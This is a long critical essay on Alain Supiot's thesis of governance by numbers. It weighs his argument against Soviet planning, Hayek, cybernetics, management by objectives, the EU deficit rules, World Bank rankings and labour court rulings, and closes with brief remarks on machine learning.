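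It is less certain how one system led to the other. In his review *La Gouvernance par les nombres* (2017), Francis Maupain describes Gosplan as a stage that paradoxically contributes to the trend towards the Total Market. Supiot says that neoliberalism emerged as the two types of regime gradually merged. But Coase and Hayek worked out their ideas decades before the Soviet Union collapsed, and Hayek did so in open opposition to planning. The 2008 essay claims more cautiously that these ideas owe their current *success* mainly to the conversion of China and Eastern Europe to the market. Supiot acknowledges in the same passage that Britain had led the way in Europe, and Margaret Thatcher came to power there ten years before the Berlin Wall fell.

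Some of the other evidence shows only that the two systems share vocabulary. Supiot notes that Stalin called people the most precious capital long before the Chicago economist Gary Becker published *Human Capital* in 1964, but does not show that Becker drew on Stalin. His slides also place Article 11 of the Soviet constitution next to the Lisbon Strategy of 2000, in which EU leaders aimed to make the EU the world's most competitive knowledge economy by 2010. Both texts set goals for an economy, but a Soviet manager who missed his target lost his bonus and perhaps his post, while EU governments that missed theirs mostly faced unflattering comparisons with one another.

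### Hayek's prices and Lange's computer

Hayek is a difficult case for Supiot, because he attacked planning on grounds that Supiot partly shares. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), he argued that the facts a planner needs are scattered among millions of people, each of whom knows the circumstances of a particular place and moment. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises and manufacturers use less of it without needing to know why. No central office could have gathered their knowledge in time, and Hayek thought much of it could not be expressed in statistics at all. In the saucepan example, the director could have learned from shop prices which pans people wanted.

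Supiot credits Hayek with the first warning against the excesses of economic targets, although Ludwig von Mises had already argued in 1920 that socialist planners could not calculate rationally. Hayek also fits the first step of the convergence argument badly, because he held that law should consist of general rules that apply equally to everyone, including the government, and that rulers should not use it to pursue particular results. He fits the second step much better. In the passages Supiot quotes, Hayek dismisses the demand for a just distribution as an "atavism", a leftover from primitive emotions, and wants to "dethrone politics" so that no majority can act on that demand. He also expects competition between societies to select the best rules, which Supiot calls normative Darwinism.

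Oskar Lange, a Polish economist who had argued since the 1930s that socialist planners could set prices by trial and error, provides better evidence for Supiot's picture. In *The Computer and the Market* (1967), he wrote that the market could count as a computing device of the pre-electronic age. Buyers and sellers adjust prices step by step until supply equals demand, and in Lange's view a computer could now solve the same equations in less than a second. Hayek had used a similar image when he compared the price system to telecommunications. A defender of planning and a defender of markets thus both described the market as a machine that processes information, but they drew opposite conclusions, since Hayek denied that anyone could collect the data that Lange's equations required.

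Kampourakis replies to Hayek that the digital economy has changed this, because large companies already plan on a vast scale with data about their customers. Kampourakis adds that prices cannot settle what counts as a need, which is a collective and political matter. On this view, planning is a way for a community to govern itself. If that is right, Gosplan's planning was less of a problem than the fact that nobody outside the leadership could question its aims.

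### Bargained statistics and post-war plans

Fayolle, who worked on the reform of Eastern European statistical offices after 1990, doubts that calculation governed the Soviet economy. Soviet statisticians had to both describe the economy and check whether each enterprise had fulfilled its plan. Because every figure could help or harm somebody, people bargained over it. To get an easier target, a director would understate his enterprise's capacity, and a ministry had its own reasons to accept the figure. Fayolle argues that the system came to depend on gaps and biases in the data. Officials also insisted on frequent and complete reports from every enterprise, which held back cheaper methods such as sample surveys. He concludes that the regime subjugated statistics as much as law.

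One of Supiot's own slides supports this. It quotes the historian of ideas Tzvetan Todorov, who wrote that in communist Eastern Europe everything was open to arrangement, negotiation or payment, and that the exception had replaced the rule. Todorov is describing personal power hidden behind numbers. Supiot can answer that the regime still justified its decisions by calculation, and Fayolle agrees that contempt for legal culture helped to ruin it. But in that case, the claim that number replaced law is true of official doctrine much more than of practice.

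Fayolle also objects that Supiot jumps from Gosplan to present-day neoliberalism, skipping the decades when Western democracies did a good deal of planning themselves. After 1945, France practised indicative planning. Officials, employers and trade unionists met in commissions to discuss projections for each industry, and the resulting targets guided public investment and credit without binding private firms. Around 1960, the national statistics office used its work to support the Plan. Fayolle calls this a governance by numbers that was both technocratic and enlightened, and links it to the growth of the welfare state. But he acknowledges that its statisticians said almost nothing about damage to the environment.

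This gap is awkward for the convergence argument. In the 2008 essay, Supiot contrasts the "communist market economy" with the 1944 programme of the French Resistance, which promised free trade unions, social security and a press independent of money. The programme also called for production to follow a plan that the state would adopt after consulting everyone involved. Supiot's own model of a just order thus included national economic targets. The model differed from Gosplan because people could still contest those targets through free unions, elections and courts.

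### Doing Business and its end

The World Bank's *Doing Business* reports are Supiot's clearest example of law as a product. From 2003, the Bank asked local lawyers and other specialists how their country's rules would treat a standard case, such as a small company that wants to register or to enforce a contract. It scored the answers on the number of procedures, the days and the cost, and later combined the scores into a ranking of some 190 economies. A government could raise its country's rank by abolishing a procedure, regardless of what the procedure had protected.

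The reports grew out of academic work such as a 2004 article by Juan Botero and colleagues, quoted in the Collège de France slides. Botero and colleagues coded the labour laws of 85 countries and combined the codes into indices in which a higher value means more legal protection for workers. The Bank's own labour indicator did the opposite, giving better scores to countries where hiring and firing were easy. After protests from trade unions and the International Labour Organization, the Bank left that indicator out of the overall ranking. The episode illustrates Supiot's point about *is* and *ought*, because the same labour code could look strong or defective depending on which end of the scale the researchers called good.

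The Bank suspended the reports in 2020, after staff reported irregularities in the data, and ended them in September 2021. An investigation by the law firm WilmerHale had found that staff changed China's figures in the 2018 edition under pressure from the Bank's leadership, which was then seeking member governments' support for a capital increase. The changes kept China in 78th place, when it would otherwise have fallen to 85th. The investigators also found improper changes in the 2020 edition that affected Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Azerbaijan. Kristalina Georgieva, the Bank's chief executive at the time of the China changes, rejected the findings about her role.

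Governments wanted a good place in the ranking, so it became something to bargain over, much as Fayolle describes for Soviet production figures. This similarity between the two systems is closer than most of those Supiot proposes, but it shows officials distorting the numbers to suit the powerful, whereas he argues that people are governed by numbers.

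## Cybernetics and the move from commands to programmes

The World Bank published a score, and governments that wanted a better one changed their laws, although the Bank could not order them to abolish a procedure. Engineers call this kind of correction feedback, in which a system uses information about its results to adjust its next action. Supiot believes that people have come to understand institutions in terms of feedback.

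A household thermostat is an example. Suppose someone sets it to 20°C, so that it turns the heating on when the room falls to 19° and off when the room reaches 21°. On a cold morning the room is at 16°, and the heating runs until the thermometer shows 21°. If somebody then opens a window and the temperature drops to 17°, the heating comes on again and runs until the room is back at 21°. The thermostat needs only a target, a measurement, and a way of acting on the difference, so it can respond to the open window without any instruction about windows.

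A clockwork timer that runs the heating for twenty minutes in every hour might also keep the room at 20° on an average day. But if the window is open, the heating still runs for only twenty minutes and the room stays cold, because the timer receives no information about the temperature. Likewise, a simple clock that loses five minutes a day will be thirty-five minutes slow after a week, because nothing in it compares the hands with the sun.

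The American mathematician Norbert Wiener named the study of such systems in *Cybernetics* (1948). *'French' Cybernetics* (Johnson, 2014) recounts that the book grew out of a lunch in Paris with the publisher Enrique Freymann, and that Wiener first considered a name based on *angelos*, Greek for messenger, before settling on *kubernētēs*, steersman. A steersman sees how far the ship has drifted off course and moves the rudder to bring it back.

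### The computer in place of the clock

Supiot argues in his course summary that the computer then replaced the clock as the model for organising work. In this model, an organisation is a programmable system whose units exchange signals and adjust to them, rather than a set of gears. He credits Wiener with first applying this model to the whole of society, in *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950).

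This account is too simple as a history of machines, because feedback is much older than the computer. From 1788 James Watt fitted steam engines with a governor, in which two spinning balls rose as the engine sped up and partly closed the steam valve. Factories had feedback devices long before Taylor timed workers with a stopwatch. Johnson also notes that Pierre de Latil, who wrote the first French book on cybernetics, insisted in 1953 that computers did not strictly belong to it.

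The computer also owed something to Taylorism. Triclot (2010), in *La machine à gouverner*, quotes Louis Couffignal, who designed early French calculating machines. Couffignal expected his machine to replace an office full of human calculators, and he saw its design above all as a problem of "scientific organisation of work", the usual French name for Taylor's method. This influence ran in the opposite direction to the one Supiot describes, in which managers copy the machine. The main change after 1948 was in the vocabulary people used to describe organisations, and Supiot's claim is strongest if it is limited to that.

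### The programmed worker

The labourer at Bethlehem Steel lifted, walked and sat down when a supervisor told him to. The programmed worker "reacts to the information reaching him from his environment", as Bogg quotes from the book. A call centre could be run in either way. A Taylorist manager would give an employee a script and four minutes for each call. If she followed the script, she would have done her job, even if the customers remained unhappy. A manager who programmed her work would give her no script, but would set a target of 90 percent satisfied customers and show her current score, 84, on her screen. She would have to work out for herself whether to talk longer, skip her break or pass difficult callers to a colleague.

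The second employee has more freedom, but she can't defend herself against a complaint by showing that she obeyed the rules. Supiot observes that such targets, which often also determine pay, transfer part of the firm's economic risk to the worker.

Supiot finds the theory behind this in *The Practice of Management* (1954) by Peter Drucker, an Austrian-born management writer. Drucker proposed that managers help set their own objectives, measure their own results and correct themselves. Such a manager does what the task requires without waiting for an order, and so acts "as a free man". Supiot points out that the book came only four years after Wiener's, but the timing does not show that Drucker borrowed from cybernetics. Drucker had already studied decentralised management at General Motors for a book he published in 1946.

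Supiot also credits Drucker with foreseeing the abuses. Drucker warned that superiors must not use the objectives as a means of domination, doubted that every objective could be expressed as a number, and thought it irrational to pursue only one. According to Supiot, managers later made all three mistakes.

His main example is a French savings bank, the Caisse d'épargne Rhône-Alpes Sud. The bank compared the results of its branches with one another and those of each employee with those of colleagues, and anyone could follow the figures live on a computer. The only official target was to do better than the others. Suppose three salespeople sell 10, 11 and 12 contracts, an average of 11. If each resolves to beat that average by one, all three sell 12 the next day, which raises the average to 12. Unlike a thermostat, which switches off at a set temperature, this system had no stopping point.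 In September 2012 a court in Lyon banned it, finding that employees could not tell at the end of a day whether they had worked well, and that this kept them under permanent stress. The court of appeal overturned the ban in February 2014.

Fayolle objects that management does more than produce programmable workers with an illusory autonomy. He says firms and public bodies also respond to employees' own aspirations and let them develop their skills independently. His evidence is slight, mainly a book by two trade unionists, but the objection is fair. Drucker's proposal could leave workers in the position of the salespeople in Lyon, but it could also let a nurse help to choose her ward's objectives and change them when they turn out badly.

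Courts commonly decide whether someone is an employee by asking how far the employer controls the work. Bogg argues that a test for visible orders may miss a worker whose employer relies on scores, so he criticises a 2017 British government review for proposing a new legal category based on control.

### A deficit target

At European level, Supiot's model case is Article 3 of the fiscal treaty that came into force in January 2013. It sets the goal of a balanced budget or a surplus and translates it into an indicator, the structural deficit, which is the deficit adjusted for the state of the economy. For most countries, this may not exceed 0.5 percent of national output. The treaty adds a timetable for reaching the goal and a correction mechanism that starts automatically if a country strays too far from it.

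A country might have an output of €1,000 billion and a deficit of €25 billion. Its economists estimate that a recession has left output 2 percent below normal, and that each point of lost output adds half a point to the deficit. The recession then accounts for €10 billion of the deficit, and the remaining €15 billion is structural, which is €10 billion over the limit. If other economists put the lost output at 1 percent, the structural deficit becomes €20 billion and the excess €15 billion. Nobody can observe normal output directly, so the measurement this system relies on depends on economists' judgement.

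Supiot calls what such treaties do to states *asservissement*. The word means enslavement, but French engineers also use it for the control of one mechanism by another. Johnson quotes a 1954 introduction to cybernetics by the mathematician Georges Guilbaud, who explains that the master commands and the slave does the tiring work. The double meaning suits Supiot's argument, but it also shows that an element of command remains. The treaty obliges governments to write the rule into binding national law, and the European Court of Justice can fine those that do not. Politicians can also override the mechanism. The EU allowed governments to depart from its related deficit rules from March 2020, when the pandemic struck, until the end of 2023.

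### Who chooses the temperature

Someone in the house has to choose the 20° that a thermostat maintains, and a better thermostat will not settle a family's disagreement about the temperature. Supiot, drawing on Canguilhem, argues that a society also has to bring in its norms from outside, whereas a healthy body keeps itself near 37° without anyone choosing the figure. In the lecture that Supiot quotes, Canguilhem calls regulation in society "something added on and always precarious".

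If Canguilhem is right, feedback can keep an institution moving towards a goal but cannot choose the goal. Supiot thinks governance by numbers conceals this choice, and he points to the two meanings of "objective". An objective is a goal somebody has picked, while an objective judgement does not depend on anybody's preferences. When an indicator serves as the goal, the two meanings merge, and the goal starts to look like a fact. The worker then has no third party to hear a complaint about the indicator.

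Canguilhem's argument is an objection to the claim that a system will find its own norm, which some economists make when they treat the market as self-correcting. It does not prove that every numerical target is illegitimate. When a parliament debates a target and votes for it, the norm comes from outside the system.

Wiener had attacked the same claim in *Cybernetics*. He wrote that many Americans held it as an article of faith that free competition regulates itself, and he thought the evidence was against them. He found in the body politic an "extreme lack of efficient homeostatic processes", meaning processes that keep it stable. He also discouraged friends who hoped that his methods would cure society's ills. The founder of cybernetics therefore agreed with Canguilhem, and the picture that Supiot criticises comes more from people who ignored Wiener's caution.

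### Dubarle's governing machine

On 28 December 1948, two months after *Cybernetics* came out, *Le Monde* published a review of it by Dominique Dubarle, a Dominican friar and logician. The headline referred to a "machine à gouverner", or governing machine. Triclot points out that hardly any computers existed at the time, and none in France. Dubarle nevertheless saw that the new machines would go beyond arithmetic, collecting and processing information to reach decisions as well as knowledge.

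Dubarle imagined that a state with such a machine would be better informed than anyone it dealt with, and that it might secure the "statistical happiness of the masses" through deliberate injustice. He wrote that Hobbes's Leviathan was only a pleasant joke compared with this.

Dubarle's review is good evidence for Supiot, because it shows an educated reader connecting the computer with government by calculation from the beginning. But Dubarle feared a single world state that stood above everyone, whereas Supiot associates cybernetics with the decline of the state. Triclot adds that the French later dropped Dubarle's alarm but kept his idea of a governing machine, which became one of the main French definitions of the computer, as a tool for the rational management of organisations.

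Wiener quoted the review at length in *The Human Use of Human Beings* and answered it. He thought the machine far too crude to take control of humanity by itself. He feared instead that a group of people might use it to control everyone else, or that leaders might adopt political techniques "as narrow and indifferent to human possibility" as if a machine had conceived them. Supiot rightly takes the book's title as a sign that work was central to the cybernetic project, but Wiener meant the title as a protest. He considered it degrading to chain a man to an oar, and almost as degrading to give him a repetitive factory job that used a tiny fraction of his brain.

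### The Soviet network that ministries blocked

The hope of harmony by calculation was not enough to produce the machinery, or the Soviet Union would have built it first. Soviet ideologists condemned cybernetics as a bourgeois pseudoscience in the early 1950s, but by 1961 the Communist Party was promoting it. In the following years Viktor Glushkov, director of the Institute of Cybernetics in Kyiv, designed a national computer network for the planned economy, known by its Russian initials as OGAS. As the historian Benjamin Peters describes the plan in *How Not to Network a Nation* (2016), a centre in Moscow would connect to about 200 regional centres, and these to as many as 20,000 terminals in factories and offices. Factories would send information up the network and receive corrected plans in return.

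Glushkov's project depended on cooperation between rival ministries. The Central Statistical Administration and the Ministry of Finance each had reason to fear a network the other might control. When the Politburo considered the plan in October 1970, the finance minister, Vasily Garbuzov, argued for a much more modest one, and the leadership approved more computers but not the national network. Ministries went on building separate systems, many of which could not exchange data. Peters concludes that the Americans succeeded with their early network because the state paid for it and researchers cooperated, while Soviet officials competed like businessmen.

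OGAS raises two difficulties for Supiot. Officials who shared the vision of a self-correcting economy still refused to build OGAS when it threatened their power, so the vision explains what people wanted much better than what they did. Glushkov also intended his computers to make central commands more accurate. Feedback can therefore serve a hierarchy, and the technology does not necessarily lead from government to governance.

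### Allegiance, courts and the return of the state

Supiot expects people without a common law to seek protection through ties of allegiance, as vassals did. For example, a small haulage firm might get four-fifths of its work from one retailer, which sets delivery targets and tracks each van by satellite. The firm remains legally independent, but it cannot risk offending the retailer, and its drivers depend on the firm in the same way. The firm and its drivers give loyalty and hope for security in return. In Supiot's account, the retailer keeps economic and technical control without an employer's legal responsibilities.

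Bogg at first found this talk of vassals odd but came to think it useful, because it shows that subcontracting is a political arrangement as well as an economic one. He is much less persuaded that the state is withering away and that law is no longer supreme. Writing in 2019, he pointed to nationalist governments in Hungary, Poland and Italy, to Brexit, and to two British statutes of 2016 that tightened the rules on immigration and strikes. These states were plainly still issuing commands. Supiot could reply that more coercion does not mean more rule of law, which also has to bind the rulers. That would defend his ideal of the rule of law, but it would not answer Bogg's objection to his claim that governance is displacing government.

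Bogg's other evidence comes from the courts. In 2013 the British government introduced fees of up to £1,200 for taking an employer to an employment tribunal, and the number of claims fell by about two-thirds. The trade union UNISON challenged the fees, and in July 2017 the UK Supreme Court struck them down because they prevented access to justice. Ministers had argued that those who use tribunals should pay for the benefit they receive. The court answered that everyone benefits when people know they can enforce their rights. The judges relied partly on the fall in claims, so they used numbers to defend a principle that they did not derive from numbers.

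The second case began when David Heller, who delivered food for Uber in Toronto, sued in 2017 to have drivers recognised as employees. His contract required all disputes to go to arbitration in Amsterdam under Dutch law. Starting arbitration would have cost him US$14,500, close to his annual earnings. Bogg cites the Ontario appeal court's 2019 decision, which held the clause invalid. Uber appealed, and in June 2020 the Supreme Court of Canada ruled against it by eight to one, finding the clause unconscionable, or grossly unfair to the weaker party. The ruling allowed Heller to ask a Canadian court whether drivers were employees, a question the Supreme Court did not decide.

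Supiot leaves room for such judgments, comparing them to an immune response in which law resists the numbers that have entered it. But the British judges relied on a centuries-old common-law right of access to the courts, and the Canadian judges on a long-established doctrine of contract. In these cases people could still appeal successfully to a common law against a government and a large company, so "dethronement" is an exaggeration.

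Legal protection for workers can also lead employers to measure them more. In 2019 the European Court of Justice held that employers must have a system for recording each worker's daily hours, because limits on working time are hard to enforce without one. Bogg first welcomed this reasoning and then, with Supiot in mind, wondered whether it might one day justify wristbands that track a worker's movements.

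### Systems that learn from data

A second edition of Supiot's book came out in 2020. In *Governance by numbers in the modern day*, he connects rule by numbers with the current digital revolution but stresses its much older roots. The Collège de France's *Governance by the numbers* sums up his position as "human beings cannot be programmed". The 2025 and 2026 works listed in Supiot's *Publications* (2026) include an article on attention in Simone Weil, a chapter on the limits of economic dogma, and *Labour Law and Debt of Life* (2026), an award speech given in Bangkok in June 2025. None of his books, chapters or articles from those two years has artificial intelligence in its title, though some may still discuss it. Other legal scholars have applied his work to digital technology. *La critique de la gouvernance par les nombres* (2025), an article in *Archives de philosophie du droit*, sets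 out in its subtitle to question the legal issues of the digital world "with Alain Supiot".

Fayolle noted in 2016 that the book hardly discusses big data, although he thought big data could justify some of Supiot's fears. He explained that a machine-learning system builds a model from the data it receives and changes its behaviour accordingly, so nobody fixes that behaviour in advance. It can also make predictions about individuals without first placing them in categories such as occupation or class. Fayolle worried that it might confine people to their own past, as when an advertiser shows customers only what resembles their earlier purchases.

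Supiot uses "programming" to mean setting a target and leaving the unit to adjust, which is close to how engineers train a system that learns. They choose a measure of error, and the system alters its internal settings to reduce it. In this sense the learning machine resembles Drucker's manager more than a clock. The word is a less obvious description of such a machine if it means writing instructions for every case, because a learning system does not work that way.

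The term fits the people being governed less well. A driver whose insurer scores his braking can correct himself only if he knows what lowers the score. If the insurer uses a model based on patterns in thousands of signals, the driver may see his score fall without learning why. The insurer is then sorting drivers more than programming them, and a court that wanted to hear both sides would have no simple rule to examine. Wiener had already considered machines that learn, and warned that they would not necessarily decide as we would have.
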